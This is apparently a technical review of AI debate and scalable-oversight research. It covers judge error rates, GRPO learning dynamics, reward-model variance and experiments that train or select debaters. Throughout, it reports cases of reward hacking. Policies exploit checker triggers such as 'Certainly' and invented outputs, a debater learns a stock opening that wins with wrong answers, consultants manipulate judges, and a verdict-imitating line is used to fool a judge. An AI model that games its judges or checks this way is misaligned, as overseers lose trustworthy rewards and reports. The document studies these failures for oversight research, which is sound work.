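Sudhir and colleagues tested the metric on 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible but wrong solution to each. It was told to base each solution on a conceptual mistake, since agents with calculators would be unlikely to get simple sums wrong. The five agent configurations were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had no calculator, so the agents with calculators had an advantage over it in tools as well as ability.

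They compared four kinds of protocol. The simplest is the unaided judge, who never reads the agent's argument and rewards the agent for agreeing with the judge's own opinion. Supervised learning on the judge's labels would do the same. In the one-sided protocol, the judge reads a single argument for one answer. They call this Propaganda and use it as a simple model of RLHF. Consultancy adds questions from the judge's side, and debate adds an opponent.

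A logarithm becomes infinite when the judge gives an answer zero probability, so the reported scores use squared errors instead. With the formula given, the ASD simplifies to 2(*T* − *F*) and ranges from −2 to 2. The last column below shows *T* − *F*, calculated from the scores.

| Protocol | ASD | *T* − *F*, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 | 68 to 71 |
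| Unaided judge | 1.235 | 62 |
| One-sided argument | 1.229 | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 | 14 to 18 |

Debate came first in all four versions, whether the debaters spoke in turn or simultaneously, and for two turns or four. Its lead over the unaided judge is modest. In simultaneous debate, the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 85%, compared with 81% without help. The difference between the unaided judge and the one-sided argument is far too small to be meaningful with 100 questions. Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

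The most striking result is consultancy's collapse. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation lets the consultant manipulate the judge, since a single argument without questions did far less damage. But some of the gap may come from the instructions, because consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. Speakers who gave a single argument had the same instructions as the debaters, which told them to expect an opponent and to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right.

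With squared errors, the metric is also closer to judge scoring than the general argument suggests. When a coin toss assigns the sides, the judge's average probability for the correct answer is ½*T* + ½(1 − *F*), or ½ + ½(*T* − *F*). A score of 2(*T* − *F*) ranks protocols in the same order, so an experimenter could have obtained the ranking above from assigned sides and the judge's stated probabilities. The two measures can disagree only when the experimenter uses logarithms or turns the probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts.

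Sudhir and colleagues also examined whether more capable agents have more incentive to be honest. They measured capability by the agent's expected score, the average of its rewards for arguing each side, weighted by how often it would choose that side. In debate, agents with higher expected scores also had higher ASDs. In consultancy, the relationship was positive in two versions and negative in the other two. Sudhir and colleagues interpreted the debate result as support for Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters lead to more truthful answers.

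That support is weak, partly because there were only five agents and partly because some of the positive relationship follows from the definitions. In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the expected score and the ASD both depend only on *T*, and both rise with *T* when it is above one half.

Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by measuring each debater's skill in matches against other debaters. They also gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings is a forerunner of the ASD, since Elo differences are log-odds on another scale. All five debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with skill on tasks with a hidden article, but showed no clear trend on the other text tasks.

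### How well can a prompted model lie?

Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models simulating honest and dishonest behaviour reasonably well when told to. If prompted models lie badly, *F* is too low and the ASD makes the protocol look better than it is. In the example above, a more skilful liar who raised *F* from 0.6 to 0.85 would lower the ASD from 0.29 to −0.06, which means lying would score higher than honesty. Kenton and colleagues are concerned that developers had trained the models in their study to be honest, which may handicap the side arguing for a falsehood. They suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful.

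Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked for such a handicap. They gave four models 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its view when the question was reworded. The models then debated both sides before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when defending the view they already held.

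This fits the idea that prompted models are poor liars, but the judge may instead have shared the debaters' opinions, which would then have won even with equally good arguments on both sides. The judge picked the same side of a given question in 78% to 86% of sessions, largely regardless of who was arguing for it. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model directly, it rated those that went against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Because questions of opinion have no answer key, the study doesn't show how far any handicap would distort an ASD on questions of fact.

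Carro and colleagues found some evidence that models choose the side they expect to be rewarded for. When a model was given a description of a judge whose outlook conflicted with its own view, it often switched to the side the judge would favour, but models rarely switched without a description. The models had been told that their task was to persuade, so this does not show what they would do by default, but it suggests that a protocol with a negative ASD could lead a model to argue against its own beliefs.

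Averaging over questions can hide cases where lying scores higher than telling the truth. Suppose the ASD is 0.5 on 90 questions and −0.5 on the other ten. The average is 0.4, but an agent that recognises the ten questions scores higher by lying on them. Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at the worst scores as well as the average, because a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could be enough to cause a serious failure.

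Even the worst score in such a test covers only the lies that the experimenters thought to include. Here, each problem had one wrong solution, argued by a model that had not been trained against this judge. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, a policy trained alone against a weak judge learned to exploit the judge's errors. An ASD measured at the start of training could not have revealed this. Experimenters could measure *T* and *F* again at intervals during training, with the current policy writing both arguments, but that requires the expensive training run that a test with prompted models is meant to avoid.

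## What a judge's error rates imply for learning

We can calculate some of the effects of a judge's errors on a policy before any training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates them for GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The judge in the paper either accepts or rejects each answer, as a set of tests does with a program.

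### From verdicts to updates

An accepted answer gets a reward *r* of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. GRPO then standardises the rewards within the group:

*Â* = (*r* − mean) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that answer. The lease example used the same rule without dividing by σ.

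A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Youden's index is the difference between them, *J* = TPR − FPR. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, whether the judge tosses a coin or accepts everything, as in OpenTrust. *J* is the accept-or-reject counterpart of *T* − *F* in the previous section.

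Suppose a fraction *p* of the policy's answers to a question are wrong. The average reward is then *q* = (1 − *p*)·TPR + *p*·FPR, and for rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). On average, a correct answer gets an advantage of (TPR − *q*)/σ and a wrong one gets (FPR − *q*)/σ. Subtracting one from the other removes *q* from the numerator:

advantage gap = *J*/σ.

In the simplest version of the model, with very small updates and only one kind of correct and one kind of wrong answer, *p* changes at the rate

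d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the direction:

- If *J* is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If *J* is zero, the updates have no overall direction.
- If *J* is below zero, wrong answers spread until they take over.

Progress is slow when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a policy that never produces a correct answer cannot start learning. Rad and colleagues summarise the effect of a judge's errors as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors slow training but don't change where it ends, as long as *J* stays positive. A judge who accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.5. When half of the policy's answers are correct, it learns from this judge half as fast as from a perfect one. But developers often add a penalty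 for drifting away from the starting model. Training then settles at an error rate that depends on *J*, so a worse judge also produces a worse final policy.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They treated the test suite results as the truth and randomly flipped some of them, which let them set both error rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives the average over five runs after 1,410 updates.

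| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. None of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one by the end, so the runs were too short to show whether errors affect only the speed of learning.

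At a *J* of 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. The advantage gap can explain this for a policy that is usually wrong. If the model solved each problem 12.8% of the time, the gap would start at about 1.56 with a judge whose only error is rejecting correct programs. It would start at about 0.68 with a judge whose only error is accepting wrong ones, because that judge's rewards have a larger σ. Rad and colleagues instead point to the last stage of training, but their equations predict the opposite order at that stage, with errors disappearing faster when the judge never rejects a correct program.

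### When accuracy picks the wrong judge

If half of the answers are correct, judge accuracy is ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR), which equals (1 + *J*)/2, so ranking judges by accuracy is the same as ranking them by *J*. More generally, if a fraction *c* of the answers is correct, accuracy is *c*·TPR + (1 − *c*)·(1 − FPR), and the two rankings can differ when *c* is not ½. When a good policy gives mostly correct answers, accuracy mostly measures how often the judge accepts correct answers.

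The two judges below are invented for illustration.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 85% | 20% |
| Accuracy when 90% of answers are correct | 87% | 62% |
| Accuracy when 50% of answers are correct | 55% | 70% |
| *J* | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Advantage gap when 90% of answers are correct | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Anyone choosing a judge by accuracy on the policy's own answers would pick judge A, which scores 25 points higher than judge B, but training with A pushes the policy towards the truth only about half as strongly. Without the division by σ, A's push would be a quarter as strong as B's. No scaling helps when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. If verdicts are independent, this happens in about 61% of groups of eight with judge A and about 1% with judge B.

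*J* also avoids the weakness of macro-F1, because a judge that accepts answers at random has a *J* of 0 whatever share it accepts. The error rates in Elasky and colleagues' three successful model pairings imply that debate raised *J* by roughly 0.07 to 0.10.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*J* depends on which answers the policy currently gives, so it can change during training even if the judge does not. In another invented example, a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but always accepts a rare kind of wrong answer that quotes a made-up clause of the lease. At first, 50% of the policy's answers are correct, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways and 1% quote a made-up clause.

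Suppose each update multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(η*Â*), where *Â* is that kind's average advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Rad and colleagues derive this rule for training that penalises large departures from the current policy. The average reward affects all kinds equally, so the rescaling cancels it. The probability of a kind of answer with acceptance rate *a* has therefore changed by a factor proportional to e^(*aS*), where *S* is the sum of η/σ over all updates so far.

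| *S* | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Made-up clause | Average reward | Judge accuracy | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.53 | 92% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 90.9% | 7.0% | 2.1% | 0.89 | 93% | 0.64 |
| 7.5 | 97.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.95 | 92% | 0.00 |
| 78 | 50.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.97 | 48% | −0.05 |
| 150 | 2.7% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.00 | 3% | −0.05 |

The policy improves until *J* reaches zero, which happens when made-up clauses account for more than 94% of the remaining errors. At that point the judge is still 92% accurate, about the same as at the start. The average reward rises throughout, so neither measure reveals the decline that follows. The decline is slow because the judge accepts made-up clauses only five percentage points more often than correct answers. Made-up clauses take about seven times as many updates to reach half of all answers as the policy took to reach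 its peak. Stopping early would avoid most of the damage, but a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

The outcome depends on the update rule. In Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO without that penalty, how much training changes the probability of each kind of answer also depends on how common that kind already is. The made-up clauses would then become less common relative to correct answers at first, and might not recover within a realistic training run.

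Rad and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem, because they flipped verdicts at random, and a policy cannot learn to cause random errors. Systematic errors depend on what the answer contains, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and adding errors to a perfect checker.

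Random errors mostly slowed training. Systematic rejections had the same effect, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, one model switched to Chinese, and the other found a way to confuse the program that detected the language. Systematic acceptances did lasting damage, and the extent depended on the text that triggered acceptance. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the trigger was "python", it learned to write code followed by an invented output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with the perfect checker.

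Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the triggering behaviour is at the start and whether it tends to go with right or wrong answers. Common behaviours that go with wrong answers lead to collapse, while rare ones usually die out before they matter, which counts against the made-up-clause example. However, their perfect checker also accepted every correct answer, so a wrong answer with the trigger could only score the same as a correct one. If a judge sometimes rejects correct answers, wrong answers of a kind the judge always accepts have a small advantage. They did not test this case in their main experiments.

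The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well the trained policy performed. In one test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the truth, either on both sides or on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse policies, probably because it pushed the model steadily towards over- or underestimating. Using a perfect checker at one step in ten largely prevented the milder failures, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

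Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that an error's frequency matters less than whether a policy can find and reproduce it. In one study they cover, a policy found that a judge model approved of a stock opening, and "Thought Process:" came to make up 94% of its outputs. They note that no theory comparable to Rad and colleagues' yet exists for errors that a policy can exploit. Even random errors harm some models more than others. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the resulting *J* of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

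### Rewards that barely differ

Reward models usually give graded scores instead of a yes or no, and developers commonly rate them by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that pairwise accuracy is not enough, because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. They measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores across the current policy's answers to a question. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers.

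A reward model that gives every correct answer 0.51 and every wrong one 0.50 always ranks correct answers above wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct, its reward variance is 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for scores of 1 and 0. Razin and colleagues show that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes training time at least proportional to *V*^(−1/3), where *V* is the initial reward variance averaged over the training questions. Cutting *V* by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

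Two further theorems follow from this one. The first is that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model from which the policy learns arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one from which it learns quickly because one good answer scores much higher than all the others. The second is that the better of two reward models for one policy can be the worse for another, because the variance depends on which answers the policy tends to give. Both proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer.

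In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, on general user requests. They treated the scores of a strong existing reward model as the truth. They trained five weaker reward models on its preferences and made a flattened copy of it, which kept all answers in the same order but moved their scores closer together. On the policy's own answers, the five weaker models ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly, but their reward variance was higher, at 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.26 for the original and 0.11 for the flattened copy.

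The policy improved much more slowly with the flattened copy than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the training questions, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training on the true reward. Across the seven rewards, the improvement in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and overall accuracy. Seven rewards is a small sample, and the flattened copy, which the researchers built to be accurate but to produce slow learning, helps make the correlation with accuracy negative.

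Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where true quality levels off sooner with a weaker reward model and may then fall because of reward hacking. Variance doesn't help without accuracy. A judge that tosses a coin gives rewards with the largest variance possible for a yes-or-no judge, but its *J* is zero. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not the largest gain in true quality.

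Dividing by σ, as GRPO does, gives every question the same spread of rewards, but it also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the unavoidable noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the reward variance. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results with a learned reward model, whose scores are noisy, and made little difference where rewards were free of noise.

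Some scoring errors can speed up learning. A policy can shift probability toward mediocre answers and get stuck on them for a long time. According to a theorem in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), scoring those answers lower than they deserve can help the policy move on to better ones.

None of this applies to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however close together its scores are. A best-of-N experiment therefore cannot detect a reward model that orders answers well but from which a policy learns slowly.

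### A check with naturally leaky tests

Most of these experiments used errors the researchers had introduced themselves. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used errors already present in MBPP, a common set of programming problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, rewarding it for passing either the original tests or a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, with 400 updates per run, and fixed the main predictions and analyses in advance.

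The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems marked with the larger test sets, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the model trained on the original ones. The one-sided 95% upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set. The policy did not exploit the original tests more as training went on. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no significant trend.

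Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang also trained these models for 800 updates and found no growth. The experiment was sensitive enough to make this convincing for one model, but for the other it would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

Weak tests that still separate right from wrong on average have a *J* well above zero, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong programs should not spread, and they did not. The theory also predicts that wrong programs should gradually disappear, but this happened only to some extent, and in only one of the three models. Zhang's explanation is that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so the verdicts don't distinguish them. The same tie occurred in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, and test suites differ in this respect from judges who often reject correct answers.

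The errors were concentrated in problems whose original tests were weak, which Zhang had looked for before training by sampling 16 programs per problem. On the problems with detected weaknesses, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. On closer inspection, only about half of the rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests were really wrong. The others failed for reasons such as defects in the stricter tests. The models had produced the same characteristic wrong results before training, which suggests that the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes and did not introduce new ones. The study shows that an average *J* can be a good guide under mild optimisation pressure, but it covers only small models, short programs and short training runs, so it does not show that weak tests are safe in general.

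### What debate theory assumes about learning

Theoretical work on debate instead approaches errors through what debaters do once training is complete. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes optimal play. Later work has changed the rules of the game, but its guarantees still concern debaters at an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers training methods that converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as possible. The main debater then answers correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error allowance. This holds if its claims do not depend on a small part of the evidence and it claims only what it can work out. Developers could tell from the debater's average payoff whether training had succeeded. *How to Have a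 Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds only on average over questions. It offers a protocol with worst-case guarantees that apply when each debater's strategy is the best one whatever the opponent does, a stronger kind of equilibrium.

Real training may not reach any such point. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a debate-trained system is safe. This includes showing that training has converged, and that it has converged to the equilibrium the theory describes. According to the paper, there is considerable uncertainty about whether ordinary training could get there in a realistic time, and the lack of any guarantee that the model explores enough alternatives is a major gap.

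Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study learning in a model where a new question arrives in each round. A proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, a responder argues against it, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the correct answer. Success means few wrong proposals over all rounds.

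Lechner and colleagues show that rewarding debaters for winning can fail even with a judge who makes no mistakes. When the proposer gives a correct answer with an irrefutable argument, the responder loses whatever it does. In the worst case this happens in every round, so a responder that minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to prefer one strategy to another. In one example, it may therefore reply in a way that lets wrong answers through, and the proposer then gives wrong answers in at least a quarter of rounds on average. They propose counting only losses the responder could have avoided, which cuts the expected number of wrong answers in this example to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

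This change is not always enough. In another example, opposing debaters can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters that cooperate to minimise mistakes are wrong at most once. The example is artificial, since all the possible judges agree on the correct answer to every question but one. This lets the cooperating debaters work out nearly all the answers in advance. The opposing debaters do worse because they try to win verdicts instead of minimising mistakes.

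Lechner and colleagues also consider a judge who gives the wrong verdict in *k* rounds. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that the best cooperating learner makes in the worst case when the judge is always right. For some sets of judges, every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to *kd*, and one learning method makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after every round except for *k* false ones, it makes about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.

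This result is compatible with "rate, not fate" because the two measure different things. Rad and colleagues follow a policy that samples many answers to the same questions, so random errors average out. Lechner and colleagues count every mistake made during learning. Their setting allows one verdict per question, and their general bound assumes that errors in those verdicts fall where they do the most harm.

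The paper contains no experiments, and its examples use single-bit arguments and judges designed to make learning hard. It shows that good play at equilibrium does not guarantee good learning, but not how often learning would fail when developers train language models. Its suggestion that cooperating debaters may learn better is also hard to put into practice, because those debaters aim to minimise mistakes, which they cannot observe, while a training algorithm can reward only the verdicts. If developers rewarded two models jointly for the judge's approval, both would gain from any argument that convinced the judge, true or false, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

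## Experiments that optimise the debaters

The theory of debate depends on how debaters adapt to a judge. Prompted models have not adapted to one, so some experimenters have optimised the debaters. The earlier studies trained models to argue for assigned sides and then scored the judge. A 2026 study instead selected among a proposer's own answers and scored those answers, which comes closer to measuring a policy outcome.

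### Anthropic's training runs of 2023

In a 2023 progress update, the AI developer Anthropic described training versions of its Claude 2 model to debate questions about the QuALITY stories. Each question had two possible answers. The judge, also a Claude 2 model, could not see the story. The debater wrote a single argument for each answer without seeing the opposing argument, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds.

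The debater earned reward by convincing the judge. Before naming an option, the judge model gives each one a raw score, called a logit. The reward for an argument was its option's logit minus the other option's. If the logits are 2.0 for option A and 0.5 for option B, the argument for A earns +1.5 and the argument for B earns −1.5. Each reward also included a score from a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a text, but further experiments showed that this score was unnecessary. Every debate trained the same model on both sides, and neither part of the reward required an answer key.

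While the debater learned to win, the researchers trained the judge on 1,586 questions to predict the correct answer from the two arguments. They also trained a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the options. The table shows both judges' accuracy on 500 other questions.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

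Bowman (2023), in the talk slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, summarised the result as judge accuracy rising from 73% to 78% while the debaters gained 100 Elo points. The rise comes from training the judge, because each figure for the judge with arguments averages over debaters of every strength. When Anthropic compared debaters of different strengths with the same judge, it found no strong effect on accuracy. The blind judge did not improve, so the runs show that a judge trained with correct answers can learn to use arguments better.

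Anthropic's wider plan was to train a judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task. Bowman also listed transfer between domains as a next step. The 2023 runs did not test this.

The experiments produced an early case of reward hacking. Before the researchers began training the judge too, the debater found a stock opening for defending wrong answers. It granted that the correct option might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured the other one. This persuaded the judge, and the trick works on almost any question. Training the judge in parallel removed the problem, but a developer without an answer key could not do the same.

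### Training against a fixed judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters, so any change in the judge's accuracy had to come from the debaters. Their debates were also about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge, with each debater assigned one of two answers. In each of the two turns, both debaters spoke at the same time.

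The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned to imitate the verdicts and stated confidence of the human judges in two earlier studies. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. Without this fine-tuning, the judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. An earlier update from the NYU Alignment Research Group, which reported preliminary results of the same project, describes a test in which the experimenters ended speeches for the wrong answer with a line imitating the judge's verdict format. This raised the original judge's error rate by ten percentage points, but the fine-tuned judge was resistant to it.

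The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It first learned from existing debate transcripts and then from its own debates, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes two outputs for the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model. To produce these pairs, one debater wrote two speeches at each turn, so a two-turn debate branched into four endings. The judge scored each ending. Each second-turn speech received the score of its ending, and each first-turn speech received the average score of the two endings that followed it.

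Standard DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. They trained the model to prefer speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

*P* = σ(γ(*r*₀ − *r*₁)),

where *r* is the judge's confidence in the debater's side, σ is the logistic function and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech leads to a confidence of 0.7 and the other to 0.5, the target is σ(1.4), or about 0.80. No correct answers enter this calculation.

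After two rounds of training, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches, the debater won 82.5% of its matches against the version that had learned only from transcripts. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the trained debater (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in the same way persuaded the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but judge accuracy did not improve.

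After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultant quoted less, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. The correlation between win rates with this judge and win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one particular judge.

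### What the consultancy baselines isolate

In a debate, unlike in assigned consultancy, the judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and hears from models trained to beat an opponent. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines to the usual one, which they call single consultancy. All three baselines use the same trained consultant. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

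| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer, which is wrong half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer in a separate session, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, by consultants who never saw each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, by debaters trained against each other | 77% |

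The step from single to ensembled consultancy shows the value of having evidence for both sides. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 after hearing the case for it, but only 0.35 after hearing the case for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, the judge is right in the first session and wrong in the second. Averaging the two gives the correct answer 0.575, so the ensembled verdict is right. This happens whenever *T* is greater than *F* in the notation of the agent score difference. The 72% is therefore also roughly the share of questions on which the consultant would have scored higher by arguing for the truth.

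Showing the judge both cases at once adds another three points. Only the last two points, between double consultancy and debate, can come from training against an opponent or replying to one. Judge accuracy was the same in single-turn debates, where no reply is possible, as in two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet play a visible role in the judge's decisions. In the preliminary study, which used only single-turn debates, double consultancy and debate did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.38).

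In these experiments, most of debate's advantage over assigned consultancy came from giving the judge two cases to compare, which a developer could also get from two consultants. The original argument for debate relies instead on an opponent exposing lies. The case for adversarial training rests more on the finding that only the debaters learned to offer more evidence.

### Why assigned sides leave no policy outcome

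The 4-point rise measures how useful the debater's speeches are to a judge. It does not measure whether the debater has become more likely to give correct answers, because the debater never chooses an answer. The prompt assigns the debater a side, and both speeches in every training pair defend that side. An update can make one way of arguing for "yes" more probable than another, but it never directly rewards answering "no" over answering "yes".

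A policy π(*y* | *x*) chooses the answer *y* to a question *x*. In these experiments, the experimenter supplies both the question and the answer to defend, and the model learns only which speeches to give. After training, a developer would have a better advocate for either answer, but would still have to run a debate and consult the judge to get a single answer.

In its earlier update, the NYU group said that a question for anyone who sees debate as an alignment method is whether a debate-trained model picks the right answer when it can choose its side. The group then chose to study judge accuracy, which also matters to people who want to use debate to catch bad outputs from a model they don't trust.

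Arnesen and colleagues did once ask the model to choose a side, before DPO, and it picked the correct one 66% of the time. They classed the questions it got right as easy and the others as hard. The judge in a debate was right 82.5% of the time on the easy questions and still right 65.7% of the time on the hard ones, so the debates often contained useful evidence that the model had not used when choosing.

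These figures suggest how much a policy might have learned. In a debate between two copies of one model, the judge is right whenever the copy defending the correct answer gets the higher reward. A model that could choose its side and predict every verdict would therefore choose correctly on about 77% of questions, compared with 66% before. But predicting verdicts from the question alone is a separate skill that the experiment did not train, so a real policy might do worse. It might also do better if the judge's errors are mostly noise that averages out.

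Training may also barely change the debaters, and then the results are weak evidence about the protocol. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability. The estimator's calibration did not reliably improve, and the prover's reward stayed near or below zero. They attribute these failures to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence for this explanation is weak, because the prover in their main run stayed almost identical to the model it started from, and in a sample transcript it produced subclaims unrelated to the original claim. Most of the work used a model with 1 billion parameters, and 120 training steps with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days.

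### Selecting among the proposer's own answers

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment published an experiment that used best-of-N selection to avoid the expense of training. The proposer wrote its own solution to an open-ended problem instead of defending an assigned side. Khan and colleagues had also used best-of-N to make debaters more persuasive, but they assigned the sides and scored the judge. Arcadia Alignment measured proposer accuracy, the probability that the selected solution is correct.

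For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution, then 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produces a tree with 50,000 complete debates. The judge reads each debate and answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Generating a full tree with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main debater, costs about $500.

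The selection starts with the last speech and works back to the solution. In the version without rebuttals, it works like this:

1. For each solution, best-of-*m* favours the critiques that lead to the lowest judge scores.
2. The average score under those critiques becomes the solution's value.
3. Best-of-*n* favours the solutions with the highest values.
4. An answer key then gives the probability that the selected solution is correct.

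With rebuttals, the proposer also selects its best replies to each critique before step 1. The experimenters can set the pressure on each role separately by changing *m* or *n*, without generating any new text. In a pool of *N* solutions, the one ranked *k*-th from the bottom has probability

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

of being selected. With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution's probability rises from 2% to about 18%.

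When *m* is 1, the critic is not optimised to win beyond what its prompt does, and the solution's value is the average over all 50 critiques. The lease question, an invented example, can illustrate when a stronger critic would make a difference. The judge slightly prefers the wrong answer, "yes", until a critique quotes clause 31.

| Answer | Judge alone | Average critique | Strongest critique |
|---|---|---|---|
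| "No" (correct) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| "Yes", if half the critiques quote clause 31 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
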